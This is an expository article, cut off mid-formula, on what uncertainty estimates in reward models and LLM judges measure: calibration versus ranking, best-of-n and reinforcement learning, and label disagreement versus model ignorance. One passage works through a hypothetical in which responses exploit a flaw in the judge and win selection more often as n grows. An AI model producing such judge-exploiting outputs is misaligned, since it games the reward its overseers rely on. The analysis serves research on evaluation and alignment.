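# What uncertainty estimates in reward models and AI judges are for

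## Learned judges and the numbers they report

A learned judge is a trained model that scores or compares the outputs of other AI systems. A reward model, the older kind, is fitted to human or AI preferences and returns a single number for a prompt and response. An LLM judge is a large language model that receives an output and grading instructions and writes a verdict. Developers use both to train chatbots and agents, to pick the best of several drafts, to compare models and to monitor systems in use. Many judges also report some estimate of their uncertainty.

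People train judges because they often cannot write down what they want. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. Nobody knows how to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings, though a person can recognise it. A person could in principle rate every attempt, but a learning system may need thousands of hours of experience. So they asked people to compare pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, fitted a reward function to the answers, and used it to rate everything else. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

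Researchers use LLM judges for the same reason, to avoid paying for human ratings. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wanted to rank chatbots this way. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, they found that GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other. Some training needs no learned judge, because a program can check many answers in mathematics and coding. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a newer practice in which an LLM judge assesses a response against a list of explicit criteria, called a rubric, and the training system combines the results into one reward.

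### Training a reward model

The usual training data are comparisons: a prompt $x$, a response $y^+$ that the annotator preferred, and a response $y^-$ that lost. To turn these into scores, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the probability of preferring one response to another depend on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

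Here $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two gives 0.88. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting who wins.

Training then adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the cross-entropy loss over $n$ comparisons:

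$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

A comparison adds 0.13 to the sum if the model gets it right by two points, 0.69 if the scores are tied, and 2.13 if the model gets it wrong by two points. This is logistic regression on score differences (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). To correct for careless raters, Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which keeps every predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95 however far apart the scores are.

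Only differences enter the formula. Add any amount $C(x)$ to the score of every response to a prompt, and it cancels:

$$\sigma\big([r(x,y)+C(x)] - [r(x,y')+C(x)]\big) = \sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)$$

The loss does not change either, so no number of comparisons can determine $C(x)$. A raw score therefore has no fixed zero, and because the constant can differ between prompts, a response that scores 3 on one prompt need not be better than a response that scores 1 on another. Comparisons do provide information about the scale. Doubling every score keeps the responses in the same order but changes a predicted probability of 0.73 to 0.88, and the data can show which prediction fits better.

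The free constant causes trouble when someone trains several reward models and treats the spread of their scores as a sign of uncertainty. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) notes that a wide spread might mean real uncertainty, or only that the models reached different but equivalent solutions. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data and found that the variance of their scores for the same response ranged from 3 to 14. The paper takes this as evidence that the models learned different preferences. They may have, but variance in raw scores can't establish this unless the constants have been fixed.

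Researchers have fixed the zero point of reward scores in different ways. Christiano and colleagues normalised each model's rewards to a mean of zero. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, added a small penalty on $(r(x,y^+)+r(x,y^-))^2$, which pulls the two scores in each pair towards opposite sides of zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for attaching uncertainty to reward models, uses the same penalty and notes that practitioners often overlook this step. Xu and colleagues avoided the need for a zero point by training a pairwise model, which takes both responses at once and estimates the difference between their scores.

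### How an LLM judge reaches a verdict

An LLM judge works by generating text. Its prompt contains the task, the output or outputs to assess and the grading rules. The model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, often after a passage of reasoning, and a simple program extracts the verdict from the text. The reasoning can improve accuracy. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether judges assess content rather than style, Xu and colleagues report 78.9% accuracy for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and 46.6% for a leading reward model, which is worse than guessing. But the judge may write a long argument before its verdict, which makes it too slow to score every response during training, while a reward model needs only one pass over the text.

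Zheng and colleagues distinguished three forms of verdict: comparing two answers, grading a single answer, and grading an answer against a reference solution. When a judge compares two answers, their order can change the verdict. After the researchers swapped two similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 65% of cases and an early Claude model did so in 24%. They proposed asking the judge twice, once in each order, and counting a win only if the same answer won both times.

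Single grades are also coarse. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct values when asked for scores from 0 to 100, and two thirds of the pairs of responses to the same prompt tied. On a separate set of 7,000 pairs, asking directly which response was better cut ties from 60% to 4%, so the grading format had discarded much of the available information.

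A judge's confidence in a verdict can come from three places, all of which Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tried on the same models:

- **Token probability.** Before each token, the model computes a score (a logit) for every possible continuation. If the logits for the verdicts "A" and "B" are $l_A$ and $l_B$, then $p(A) = e^{l_A}/(e^{l_A}+e^{l_B})$, and the confidence is the larger of $p(A)$ and $p(B)$.
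- **Agreement over repeated samples.** The judge answers the same question ten times with some randomness switched on. If eight answers are "A", the confidence is 0.8.
- **Stated confidence.** The prompt asks for a number along with the verdict.

None of the three methods was reliable on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs with one objectively correct response each. GPT-4o chose correctly about half the time. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and observed accuracy, was 39 percentage points for stated confidence, 47 for repeated samples and 45 for token probability. The ranking changed for the small model Mistral-Nemo, where token probability had the lowest error at 65 points and stated confidence the highest at 74.

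Token probability used to be the standard recommendation for estimating a judge's uncertainty, but it has become less useful. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that when GPT-4o wrote an explanation before grading, the standard deviation of its probabilities over possible grades fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on a scale of 0 to 1. The grade mostly follows from the argument the model has already written. Output format can have a similar effect. In *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026), GPT-4.1-mini returned its verdicts in JSON, as is common in automated pipelines, and at least 99.4% of the token probabilities were above 0.999. Token probabilities are also becoming less available. Anthropic's Claude models have never exposed them, and Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*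 (Hsiao, 2026).

Stated confidence has improved, after long being dismissed as inflated and prone to round numbers. Hsiao warned the judge in the prompt that it had been overconfident before, and asked it to argue both sides before deciding. On recent GPT models, the resulting numbers tracked expert ratings of summaries more consistently across subjective and objective criteria than scores built from token probabilities did. The comparison covers only one vendor's models because no other family still allowed it. Landesberg similarly found that asking for the probability that A beats B gave a calibration error of 0.12, compared with 0.27 for token probabilities.

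Repeated sampling can also mislead, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports one set of results on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, in which a model's own samples showed high agreement on 77% of entries, and the answer was wrong in 48% of those.

The three sources also do not measure the same underlying quantity. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found almost no correlation (0.09) between stated confidence and signals from repeated samples or the model's internal activations. Even two ways of asking for stated confidence, a number from 0 to 100 and a choice of five labels, correlated at only 0.13. The models had at most 7 billion parameters and were answering questions rather than judging, so the figures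 may not hold for a frontier judge. They are still enough reason to check before substituting one signal for another.

### Four numbers called uncertainty

In reward models and LLM judges, "uncertainty" can refer to at least four numbers: a small margin between two scores, a preference probability near one half, the spread across several models, and a low stated confidence.

For a single Bradley-Terry model, the margin and the probability are equivalent, since the probability is the margin passed through the sigmoid. They are no longer equivalent when someone averages several models or takes the probability from an LLM judge. Spread is a different kind of quantity, and *RewardUQ* separates it from the margin because a margin concerns which response people would prefer and does not estimate how far off the scores themselves might be.

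An invented case shows how far the four can diverge. A user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. Response A is a short warning and response B a long reassurance. Three reward models, trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points, give these scores:

| Reward model | Score of A | Score of B | Margin (A − B) | Probability that A is preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
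| 1 | 7.0 | 1.0 | +6.0 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 | 0.269 |
| 3 | −4.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.269 |

The average margin is 1.33 in favour of A, which corresponds to a probability of 0.79, so the pair does not look close. Averaging the three probabilities instead gives 0.51, which is almost even. The standard deviation of the margins is 4.0, three times their mean, so the models disagree widely. Suppose an LLM judge picks B and states 95% confidence. A rule that sends pairs with small average margins to a human reviewer would accept A without review, and a rule based on the judge's stated confidence would accept B. Rules based on the averaged probability or on the spread of the margins would both send the pair to the reviewer.

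Even the average of 0.51 is ambiguous, because three models that each gave a margin of 0.05 would produce the same average with no spread. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) makes this point about panels of LLM judges, where a divided result can mean that each judge is unsure or that confident judges favour different candidates. Spread measured on A's raw scores, rather than on the margins, also depends on the free constant. Adding 10 to both of the third model's scores would cut that spread from 5.5 to 3.5 without changing any prediction.

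In *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026), a panel of three LLM judges assessed the claim that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted the claim for healthy people but qualified that refutation for patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The benchmark's label was "conflicting", which the panel could have chosen, but it returned "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96.

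### Selecting and training with a judge

Judges' scores steer other systems in two main ways. In best-of-n, a model generates $n$ responses to a prompt and the system keeps the one that the judge scores highest. Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the model itself, known in this setting as the policy $\pi$, so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The standard objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

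where the KL term measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point $\pi_0$, and $\lambda$ sets the price of moving. The per-prompt constant is harmless in both procedures: it cannot change which of $n$ responses to one prompt comes first, and it adds the same amount to the objective whatever the policy does. The judge's errors are not harmless. Both procedures search for high scores, and a response can score highly because it is good or because the judge is wrong about it.

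Uncertainty estimates may help with that problem and with three others. A pipeline can let a cheap judge decide the easy cases and defer the rest to a stronger judge or a human. A monitoring system can send an alert when a judge's suspicion score crosses a threshold. A team with a small annotation budget can label the cases that would improve the judge most. A training run or a best-of-n system can optimize cautiously by lowering the scores of responses when those scores rest on little evidence.

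These uses may require different properties of the uncertainty estimate. Some may only need the judge to rank cases correctly (ranking quality). Others may need its probabilities to match observed frequencies (calibration), or may need an indication of where it lacks data (the judge's ignorance). Developers most often publish a calibration error. We need to know which property each use depends on, and whether a low calibration error would show that a judge has it.

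## Ranking well and being calibrated

A judge's pairwise accuracy is the share of response pairs in which it gives the better response to a prompt the higher score. Most reward-model benchmarks report this figure or a close variant. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes the test harder by offering four responses per prompt, usually with only one correct, so random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%.

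Sometimes each response has its own label, acceptable or unacceptable. Developers then use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen acceptable response $Y^+$ outscores a randomly chosen unacceptable one $Y^-$, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(Y^+) > s(Y^-)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}P\big(s(Y^+) = s(Y^-)\big)$$

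A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. If the calculation pools responses to different prompts, the free constant in a reward model's scores can distort the result. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback; Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) dealt with this by first rescaling each prompt's scores to run from 0 to 1.

Accuracy and AUROC ignore everything about the scores except their order. Calibration concerns the values. A judge that states a probability $p(X)$ for an outcome $Y$ (1 if the response is acceptable, 0 if not) is calibrated when, for every value $v$ it states,

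$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid p(X) = v] = v$$

so that 70% of the responses it rates at 0.7 are acceptable. The expected calibration error measures the average departure from this:

$$\text{ECE} = \mathbb{E}\,\Big|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid p(X)] - p(X)\,\Big|$$

In practice, researchers sort the stated probabilities into bins and compare the average probability in each bin with the observed frequency. For reward models, *RewardUQ* enters every comparison twice, once in each order, because a probability of 0.8 that A beats B is also a probability of 0.2 that B beats A. ECE has well-known faults, including that a tiny change in the predictions can change it a lot.

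The Brier score is the mean squared gap between stated probability and outcome. Suppose a judge uses a limited set of values, and $n_k$ of the $N$ cases receive the value $p_k$. Write $\bar{y}_k$ for the observed frequency among those cases and $\bar{y}$ for the frequency overall. The score then splits exactly into three terms:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2 = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k - \bar{y}_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar{y}_k - \bar{y})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$$

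The calibration term is a squared version of ECE. Resolution is large when the judge sorts cases into groups with very different outcome frequencies, and it improves the Brier score by lowering it. The last term depends only on the cases. A judge can therefore improve its Brier score by discriminating better while its calibration stays the same, although papers often list the score among their calibration metrics.

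### Two judges

Suppose 500 of 1,000 responses are acceptable. Judge A assigns a probability of 0.51 to every acceptable response and 0.49 to every unacceptable one. Judge B assigns 0.5 to all of them.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1 | 0.5 |
| ECE | 0.49 | 0 |
| Calibration term | 0.2401 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.25 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.2401 | 0.25 |

Judge A always ranks responses correctly, but its ECE is very poor because the responses it rates at 0.51 are always acceptable. Judge B has a perfect ECE, but its scores give no information about individual responses. Their Brier scores are nearly equal, so someone who saw only those would think the judges were similar.

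Gopalan and Hu (2025) point out in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that a forecaster who always states the overall average, as Judge B does, is perfectly calibrated. They also explain how calibration helps with decisions. If carrying an umbrella on a dry day means a loss of 0.1 and getting caught in the rain without one means a loss of 0.9, a person should carry it whenever the chance of rain is at least 0.1. Someone who has only a calibrated forecast can apply that rule directly to the forecast. A similar rule for judges might accept a response when its probability of being acceptable is at least 0.9. That rule would reject all 500 good responses if it were applied to Judge A's numbers.

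Both failures occur in real systems. Wisconsin's public schools have a system that predicts each student's chance of graduating on time. Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2025), in *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*, note that its probabilities do not match graduation rates, though students in its "high risk" category do graduate less often than the others. A school could use the categories to decide whom to help first, but it could not use the probabilities to budget for dropouts. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) reports that one variant of Bradley-Terry training for reward models tended to gain some accuracy while its Brier score and cross-entropy got worse. The many tied scores that Landesberg got from GPT-5 are a partial case of Judge B's failure, since tied scores cannot rank the items that share them.

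### What rescaling can repair

Anyone with labelled cases can fix Judge A by replacing 0.51 with 1 and 0.49 with 0. This is a monotone rescaling, which applies an increasing function $f$ to every number. Since $f(a) > f(b)$ exactly when $a > b$, the order stays the same, and so do accuracy and AUROC. The most common version, temperature scaling, divides every margin by a constant $T$ before applying the sigmoid. A $T$ above 1 pulls overconfident probabilities towards one half.

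No function can fix Judge B. It receives the same input for every response and must return the same output.

Judges that sometimes rank verdicts in the wrong order fall in between. Suppose that verdicts with a stated confidence of 0.6 are right 70% of the time, and equally many verdicts at 0.8 are right 50% of the time. A strictly increasing function has to keep the second group above the first, so it can't map both to their true frequencies. A function that allows ties could assign 0.6 to both. That would calibrate the judge but remove the distinction between the groups, which was informative even though it was reversed. An increasing function can fully calibrate a judge without losing such distinctions only where the observed frequency rises with the stated confidence.

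A high calibration error is therefore often easier to fix than a low AUROC. Judge A is the better choice for someone with a few hundred labels to spare.

### Averages over a population

The definition of calibration averages over some population of cases, and Derr and colleagues make that population an explicit part of the definition. This averaging can cause two problems.

Suppose a judge states 0.8 confidence in each of 1,000 verdicts. On 800 everyday questions it is right 88% of the time, or 704 times. On 200 medical questions it is right 48% of the time, or 96 times. It is therefore right on 800 of the 1,000 questions, which gives it an ECE of zero even though its medical verdicts are less accurate than a coin toss. Gopalan and Hu describe the same problem in a predictor of disease risk that is accurate on average but wrong for patients with a particular medical history.

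If users change their habits so that half their questions are medical, overall accuracy falls to 68% and the ECE rises from 0 to 0.12, although the judge has not changed. A developer who calibrated the judge on last year's traffic could not have predicted this from last year's ECE.

Applying one rescaling to all the verdicts can't help, because they all have the same confidence, 0.8. Correcting each group separately does help, by changing the confidence to 0.88 for everyday questions and 0.48 for medical ones. This also improves the ranking across the two groups, which no single increasing function could do, because it uses information about the type of question that the judge's confidence didn't reflect. Multicalibration requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection. Someone still has to choose the groups, and calibration isn't guaranteed for any group they didn't think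 of.

Ranking quality depends on the population of responses too. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares a reward model trained on responses from the policy it would later score with one trained on responses from a public dataset. The first ordered 66.0% of the policy's own pairs correctly and 63.0% of the public pairs. The second ordered 58.7% and 76.2% correctly. A benchmark built from public responses would have favoured the second model by 13 points, even though it was worse at ranking that policy's responses. Training also changes the policy, so the responses a judge scores during training move away from the set it was tested on.

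### Whether order is enough for optimization

Since rescaling can fix calibration afterwards, one might conclude that a reward model needs only to get the order right. The argument runs as follows:

1. Optimization uses the judge only to compare responses to the same prompt.
2. What happens next depends on which response scores higher and not on the size of the gap.
3. A judge that orders more test pairs correctly will therefore select better responses and train better policies.

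If all of this were true, developers could pick reward models by accuracy and forget about calibration.

This is nearly true for best-of-n, because applying any increasing function to the scores leaves the same response ranked first. Judge A would pick an acceptable response whenever the sample contained one. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model with perfect accuracy is always optimal for best-of-n.

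Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, extend the argument to imperfect judges. Earlier theoretical work measured a reward model's quality by the squared error of its scores and found best-of-n suboptimal. They object that doubling every score changes the squared error but not the selected response. They instead measure how often the judge and the true reward disagree about which of two responses, drawn at random from the model, is better. When that rate is small and $n$ is well tuned, best-of-n achieves a nearly optimal win rate, the share of comparisons it wins against an ordinary response.

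The condition on $n$ matters because a judge can order most random pairs correctly and still misrank the top responses, from which best-of-n selects. Suppose 1% of a model's responses exploit a flaw in the judge, which scores them above everything else although they are the worst of all, and the judge orders every other pair correctly. A random pair contains exactly one exploit about 2% of the time, so pairwise accuracy is 98%. With $n = 4$ the system picks an exploit 4% of the time. With $n = 100$ it does so 63% of the time, because $1 - 0.99^{100} = 0.63$. Sriraman and Block confirm that plain best-of-n remains vulnerable to this kind of failure as $n$ grows, and they propose a variant that penalises unlikely responses. Win rate also counts a slight loss and a disastrous one equally, and their guarantee does not extend to the average true reward. So even for best-of-n, ranking well is enough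 only if the judge correctly orders the candidates that compete for first place.

Reinforcement learning breaks the argument at an earlier point, because the size of the gaps matters. In the simplest model of policy-gradient training, which Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, each response $y$ has a logit that changes at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

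where $\pi(y)$ is the response's current probability and $V$ is the policy's average score. Take a policy that produces one acceptable and one unacceptable response equally often. With Judge A's scores the average is 0.5, and the acceptable response's logit rises at a rate of $0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.005$. With scores of 1 and 0 it rises at $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, fifty times as fast, though the order is identical.

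The gaps also affect where training ends. The policy that maximises the standard objective, with its KL price $\lambda$, is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a score lead of 0.02 multiplies a response's odds against its rival by 1.02, and a lead of 1 multiplies them by 2.7. Doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving $\lambda$, so a developer can correct a wrong overall scale by adjusting $\lambda$. A single value of $\lambda$ can't correct leads that are too small on some prompts and too large on others.

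Razin and colleagues study reward variance, the spread of a reward model's scores over the responses a policy is likely to produce. They prove that the time training needs to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to $\text{variance}^{-1/3}$. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum ten times longer. A reward model can have perfect accuracy and almost no variance if it gives nearly equal scores to everything the policy usually writes and has large gaps only between responses the policy rarely writes. For a simplified policy, they also prove that training with such a model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly but scores a single good response far above the rest.

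Their main experiment tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with ArmoRM, a strong existing reward model, serving as the true reward. They trained five ordinary reward models on ArmoRM's preferences and built a sixth by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order. All the models shared the same overall scale. The squeezed model had 100% accuracy and a variance of 0.11. The other five correctly ordered 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own outputs, with variances from 0.31 to 0.63. Training with the squeezed model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training with less accurate ones.

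After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, while accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28. The negative correlation should not be taken as typical because, as the paper notes, the comparison included a model designed to have perfect accuracy and low variance. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94. High variance alone is not enough. In a second experiment, the public model RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it raised its own score the most, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise accordingly.

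Trying to fix this by multiplying the scores by a constant did not change the pattern in preliminary tests. Training estimates its gradient from a sample of responses, and when the true signal is weak, multiplying the scores amplifies the sampling noise as well as the signal.

The same experiment suggests that reinforcement learning does not need calibration, even though a calibrated Bradley-Terry model has score gaps of the right size. ArmoRM's own scores had the right gaps by definition, but their variance was only 0.26, and for the first couple of epochs a learned reward model raised the true reward faster than ArmoRM did. With longer training, the gains from a learned model level off sooner and can reverse. Exaggerated gaps can thus speed up early training, but they do not protect the policy from the judge's mistakes. Besides the right order, reinforcement learning needs separation between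 the scores of the responses that the policy actually produces, which neither accuracy nor ECE measures.

Shang and colleagues show that some ordering mistakes do no harm, although the final step of the argument assumes that all of them do. A response that scores below the policy's current average will generally lose probability anyway, so its exact score hardly matters. A wrong score for a response that the policy almost never produces also has little effect. An error can even help, as in one of their simulations, where the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and the rest have −1. The policy starts out more likely to produce the mediocre response than the best one. Training on the true rewards moves nearly all the probability to the mediocre response, where progress stalls. If a judge wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, training moves the policy straight to the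 best one.

### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts the trained policy

Researchers use accuracy to choose a reward model because training a policy with each candidate takes too much compute. This shortcut is useful only to the extent that accuracy predicts how well the trained policy performs.

Early evidence was mixed. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels and treated each in turn as the true reward. Accuracy on the original RewardBench predicted the results of best-of-n fairly well and those of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, less well. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. In the same year, Frick and colleagues trained a language model with several reward models and had human voters on the Chatbot Arena platform compare the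 results. Among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse policies.

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 partly in response, with mostly new prompts written by people. They ran best-of-16 with 113 reward models on seven tasks, and average benchmark scores tracked average results closely. Scores tracked results less closely for PPO, which they used to train 17 policies from a starting model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Poor reward models produced poor policies, but reward models scoring anywhere from about 50 to 68 on the benchmark produced similar policies, with results close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained directly on the preference data. Results fell sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy, and some of the benchmark's top scorers then gave little or no improvement. Malik and colleagues advise developers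 to copy the recipe of a leading reward model instead of downloading the model. RewardBench 2 also includes one test of gap size, which checks whether the margin between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among equally right ones, such as "red" and "blue" when the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow.

Work from 2026 is less encouraging. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. An adjusted accuracy, which leaves out mistakes that are harmless under their theory, usually predicted the gain in true reward better than plain accuracy did, but still poorly. RewardBench 2 scores predicted the gain much less well than accuracy on the training prompts did. Scores on *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, correlated weakly with results in use, though the two older benchmarks in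 its comparison had even lower correlations, at 0.14 or below. *R-Align* (2026) examined LLM judges that write out their reasons. Their accuracy clustered between 73% and 76% and was a poor predictor of the quality of the policies they trained. A score that also checked whether the judge's reasons were sound had a correlation of 0.95 with policy quality.

The table gives the correlations between benchmark accuracy and results. Spearman correlations compare rankings and Pearson correlations compare the values themselves.

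| Work | Where it measured accuracy | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | RewardBench | 0.75 (Spearman) | 0.61 (Spearman) |
| Malik and colleagues | RewardBench 2 | 0.87 (Pearson) | Rises, then levels off |
| Shang and colleagues | Training prompts | Not tested | Below 0.4, sometimes negative (Spearman) |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | Its own test set | 0.26 (Spearman) | 0.37 (Spearman) |
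| *R-Align* | HelpSteer3 | Not tested | 0.37 (Pearson) |

These figures come from different tasks and different pools of reward models, so their exact sizes aren't comparable. A high correlation is easier to get when the pool includes very bad reward models than when every model is decent, and developers usually choose among decent ones.

Part of the trouble may be that benchmarks contain responses from models other than the one being optimized, but the evidence is mixed. When Wen and colleagues replaced RewardBench's responses with ones from the model being optimized, the predictions did not consistently improve. The responses' position in the ranking made more difference. The most predictive tests compared middling responses with poor ones for best-of-n, and the best responses with middling ones for PPO. This fits the example of the exploits, because a procedure that optimizes harder depends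 more on the order near the top, which random test pairs rarely test.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) compared two kinds of LLM judge for creative writing, one that reasons before its verdict and one that answers immediately. They used the judges to train policies with online DPO, in which the policy writes two responses, the judge picks the better one, and the update uses only that verdict, not the size of the gap between the responses. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size on a fixed test set of human-written stories. The immediate judges nevertheless trained policies with a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings, and their average advantage over all eight was 126 Elo points. Reward variance can't explain this result, since no scores entered the training. The reasoning judges' higher accuracy on the test set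 failed to carry over to the stories that the policies learned to write.

A serious caveat is that the ratings came from another model, a larger judge that also answers immediately and so may favor the same kinds of outputs as the judges that won. When a different model compared the policies' outputs from two of the settings, it preferred the immediate judges' policies in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to even. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the supposedly better policy began with the same line. But a second result in the paper is harder to attribute to a shared format. Among successive versions of a single reasoning judge, the one with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than the later one with 82.3%.

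## Disagreement among people and ignorance in the judge

Neither accuracy nor calibration error shows why a judge is unsure. Suppose a reward model gives a probability of 0.5 for each of two pairs of responses. In one pair, the user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the responses differ mainly in length (356 words and 53 words). The training data contain many such comparisons, and the annotators split evenly. In the other pair, the user asked about a rare drug interaction. All pharmacists would pick the same response, but the training data contain nothing like it.

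More labels would leave the necklace probability at 0.5 because people disagree, and this is called label disagreement, or aleatoric uncertainty. The drug probability would move close to 0 or 1 with more labels because the model only lacked data. This second kind is the judge's ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty. A calibration test can't distinguish the two, because a model that assigns 0.5 to every unfamiliar pair can pass it, as Judge B did.

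The necklace prompt comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which examined the individual votes behind two public preference datasets. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, even after the researchers excluded pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference. Over 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or a prompt that people could reasonably read in two ways, so careless labelling explains little of the disagreement.

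### Splitting the total

Suppose the training data leave several versions of a judge plausible, and let $\theta$ stand for one of them. Each version gives its own probability that annotators will prefer response A. The uncertainty about the next label $Y$ then splits into two terms:

$$\underbrace{H(Y \mid x)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(Y \mid x, \theta)\big]}_{\text{label disagreement}} + \underbrace{I(Y; \theta \mid x)}_{\text{judge's ignorance}}$$

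Here $H$ is entropy, which for a two-way choice is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and 0 at a probability of 0 or 1. The total is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The expected label entropy is the entropy that would remain, on average, if we knew which version was right. The difference between the two is the mutual information $I$, which also measures how much one more label would help identify the right version.

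| Probabilities from the plausible versions | Average | Total (bits) | Label disagreement | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Half 0.99, half 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.998, 0.269, 0.269 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

The bottom row shows the earlier question about two medicines and its three reward models. *JUCAL* (2026) compares the top row to several doctors who all say they can't make a diagnosis, and the middle row to several doctors who confidently give contradictory ones. A patient should feel unsure in both cases, but finding out which doctor to trust would settle the matter only in the second.

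The averaged probability is the same in the top two rows, so no formula applied to that number alone can separate disagreement from ignorance. Bergna, Depeweg and Hernández-Lobato prove the equivalent for numerical predictions in *Decoupled PFNs* (2026). If a model predicts a normal distribution with variance $s^2$, any amount $a$ between 0 and $s^2$ could be ignorance and the remaining $s^2 - a$ noise, and the prediction would be the same. Separating the two requires extra structure or extra data.

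Asking two people about the same item makes it possible to separate disagreement from ignorance. In the top row, two independent annotators agree half the time. In the middle row they agree 98% of the time, although the judge can't predict which response they will choose. The covariance between their labels equals the variance of the probability across the plausible versions, which is 0 in the top row and 0.24 in the middle row. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) uses this to train a model that predicts pairs of labels, and the predicted correlation between them measures the model's ignorance. The same paper proves that a model trained on one label per item can estimate only the total uncertainty, and notes that most datasets have one label per item. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) extends the idea to any number of independent labels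 per item. It guarantees only that the estimated disagreement matches the real disagreement on average over all the cases that receive the same prediction.

### Calibration to a majority label

Many test sets collect several votes per item and keep only the majority. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, show that this makes calibration an ill-posed goal. Imagine an oracle that states exactly the share of people who choose each label. On an item where 60 out of 100 people choose "yes", it answers "yes" with a confidence of 0.6. The majority label is also "yes", so the test marks the oracle right. It is right on every such item, and a calibration test reports that it should have stated 1.0. If $\pi(x)$ is the share of votes for the most popular label, the oracle's calibration error is

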